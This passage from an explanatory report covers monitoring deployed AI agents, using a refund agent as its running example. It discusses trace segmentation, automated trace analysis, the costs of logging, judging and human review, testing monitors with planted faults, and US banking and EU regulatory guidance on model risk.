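Slicing the data into segments requires every trace to record the type of request and the versions of the model, instructions, tools and policy. It also brings back the problem of multiple tests. With 20 unaffected segments, the chance that at least one looks unusual at the 5% level is 64%, so the team should check any suspicious segment again on separate data.

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work. Language models called scouts read a small sample of traces and propose explanations. Investigators then test each explanation on every trace and report how common the pattern is in different groups, such as two versions of a prompt. This test isn't entirely independent, because it includes the scouts' sample. In one set of runs on difficult academic questions, 94 of the 112 wrong answers that used Python came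 from code that ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematics.

Experts then used the reports to improve the software around an agent, which raised the agent's performance by 30.4 percentage points. Experts who used the best alternative system raised it by 16.2 points. The traces came from benchmarks, and the Scale AI researchers were testing their own system. The system also needs outcome labels to separate successful from failed runs. Without labels, it can still describe how March's traces differ from February's, but someone has to judge whether the difference matters.

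Tools like this address the problem of finding the cause of a fault among connected components. Naveed and colleagues encountered this challenge most often, in 31 sources, and few of the approaches they examined help with it directly. Their review divides a production system into five layers, from data preparation to business results. No source monitored all five, and only eight monitored four.

### What monitoring costs

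In the opinion piece *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) divide the cost of monitoring into logging, automated judging and human review. They argue that recording every step is impractical for a bank with many agents, and suggest that companies log less detail and concentrate on the riskiest uses.

That advice doesn't suit the refund agent. If each trace took up 20 kilobytes, a year of complete traces would fill about 7 gigabytes, which costs very little to store. Checking that verification came before payment also requires a log of every tool call. Privacy is a better reason to limit logging, since the traces contain customers' names, addresses and complaints.

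Judging costs more, but a light first check can greatly reduce the cost. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and one that needs more computing only on what the first flagged. If the refund team sent 50 flagged runs and 50 random ones to a judge that costs $0.21 per run, it would spend $21 a day instead of the $210 needed to judge all 1,000. The random runs can reveal what the light check misses.

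Staff time is probably the largest expense. Ten labels a day take 50 hours a month. If a false alarm takes four hours to investigate, the uncorrected tests on twelve metrics would waste about another 8 hours a month, even with at most one false alarm a week.

### How well monitoring works in practice

Teams can calculate how often an alarm should go off by mistake, but it is much less certain whether monitoring helps them in practice. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which present an approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or in controlled settings, and only nine report an evaluation in live production. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift.

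The evidence is thinnest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 33 are tool websites. Some report the number of teams that use a product or the billions of outputs it has processed, but these figures show adoption rather than accuracy. Evaluations also rarely measure whether monitoring helped staff or customers.

These counts describe tools in use better than they describe research, because the review excluded methods tested only on benchmarks if practitioners had neither developed nor used them. A product may also work even if its page reports no evaluation. Still, a team that buys a monitoring tool will usually have to test it.

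Naveed and colleagues recommend planting faults and measuring how quickly and accurately the monitors detect them. The refund team could replay a healthy month through its monitors and count the alarms. It could then replay the same month with a fault added from day ten, such as payments made before verification in 2% of runs, and record how long the alarm took and whether anyone found the cause. Planted faults are easier to detect than natural ones, so the team should also check a sample of runs that set off no alarm.

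### What regulators expect

Banks, which made PSI common, have new guidance on models in general but not on agents. On 17 April 2026, the three main US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. It also describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. It doesn't mention PSI or set a threshold for drift.

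The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote says that a bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, therefore concludes that these systems aren't exempt from risk management. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

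If a bank used an agent like the shop's to handle disputed card payments, the guidance would cover a conventional fraud score that the agent consulted, but not the agent or an LLM judge. It also wouldn't cover simple rules, because its definition of a model excludes deterministic rule-based processes. The most specific guidance would therefore apply to the fraud score, which banks already know how to monitor.

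The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". In the European Union, once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, but probably not an ordinary refund agent. In the US, NIST has published the report by Rao and colleagues on the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI.
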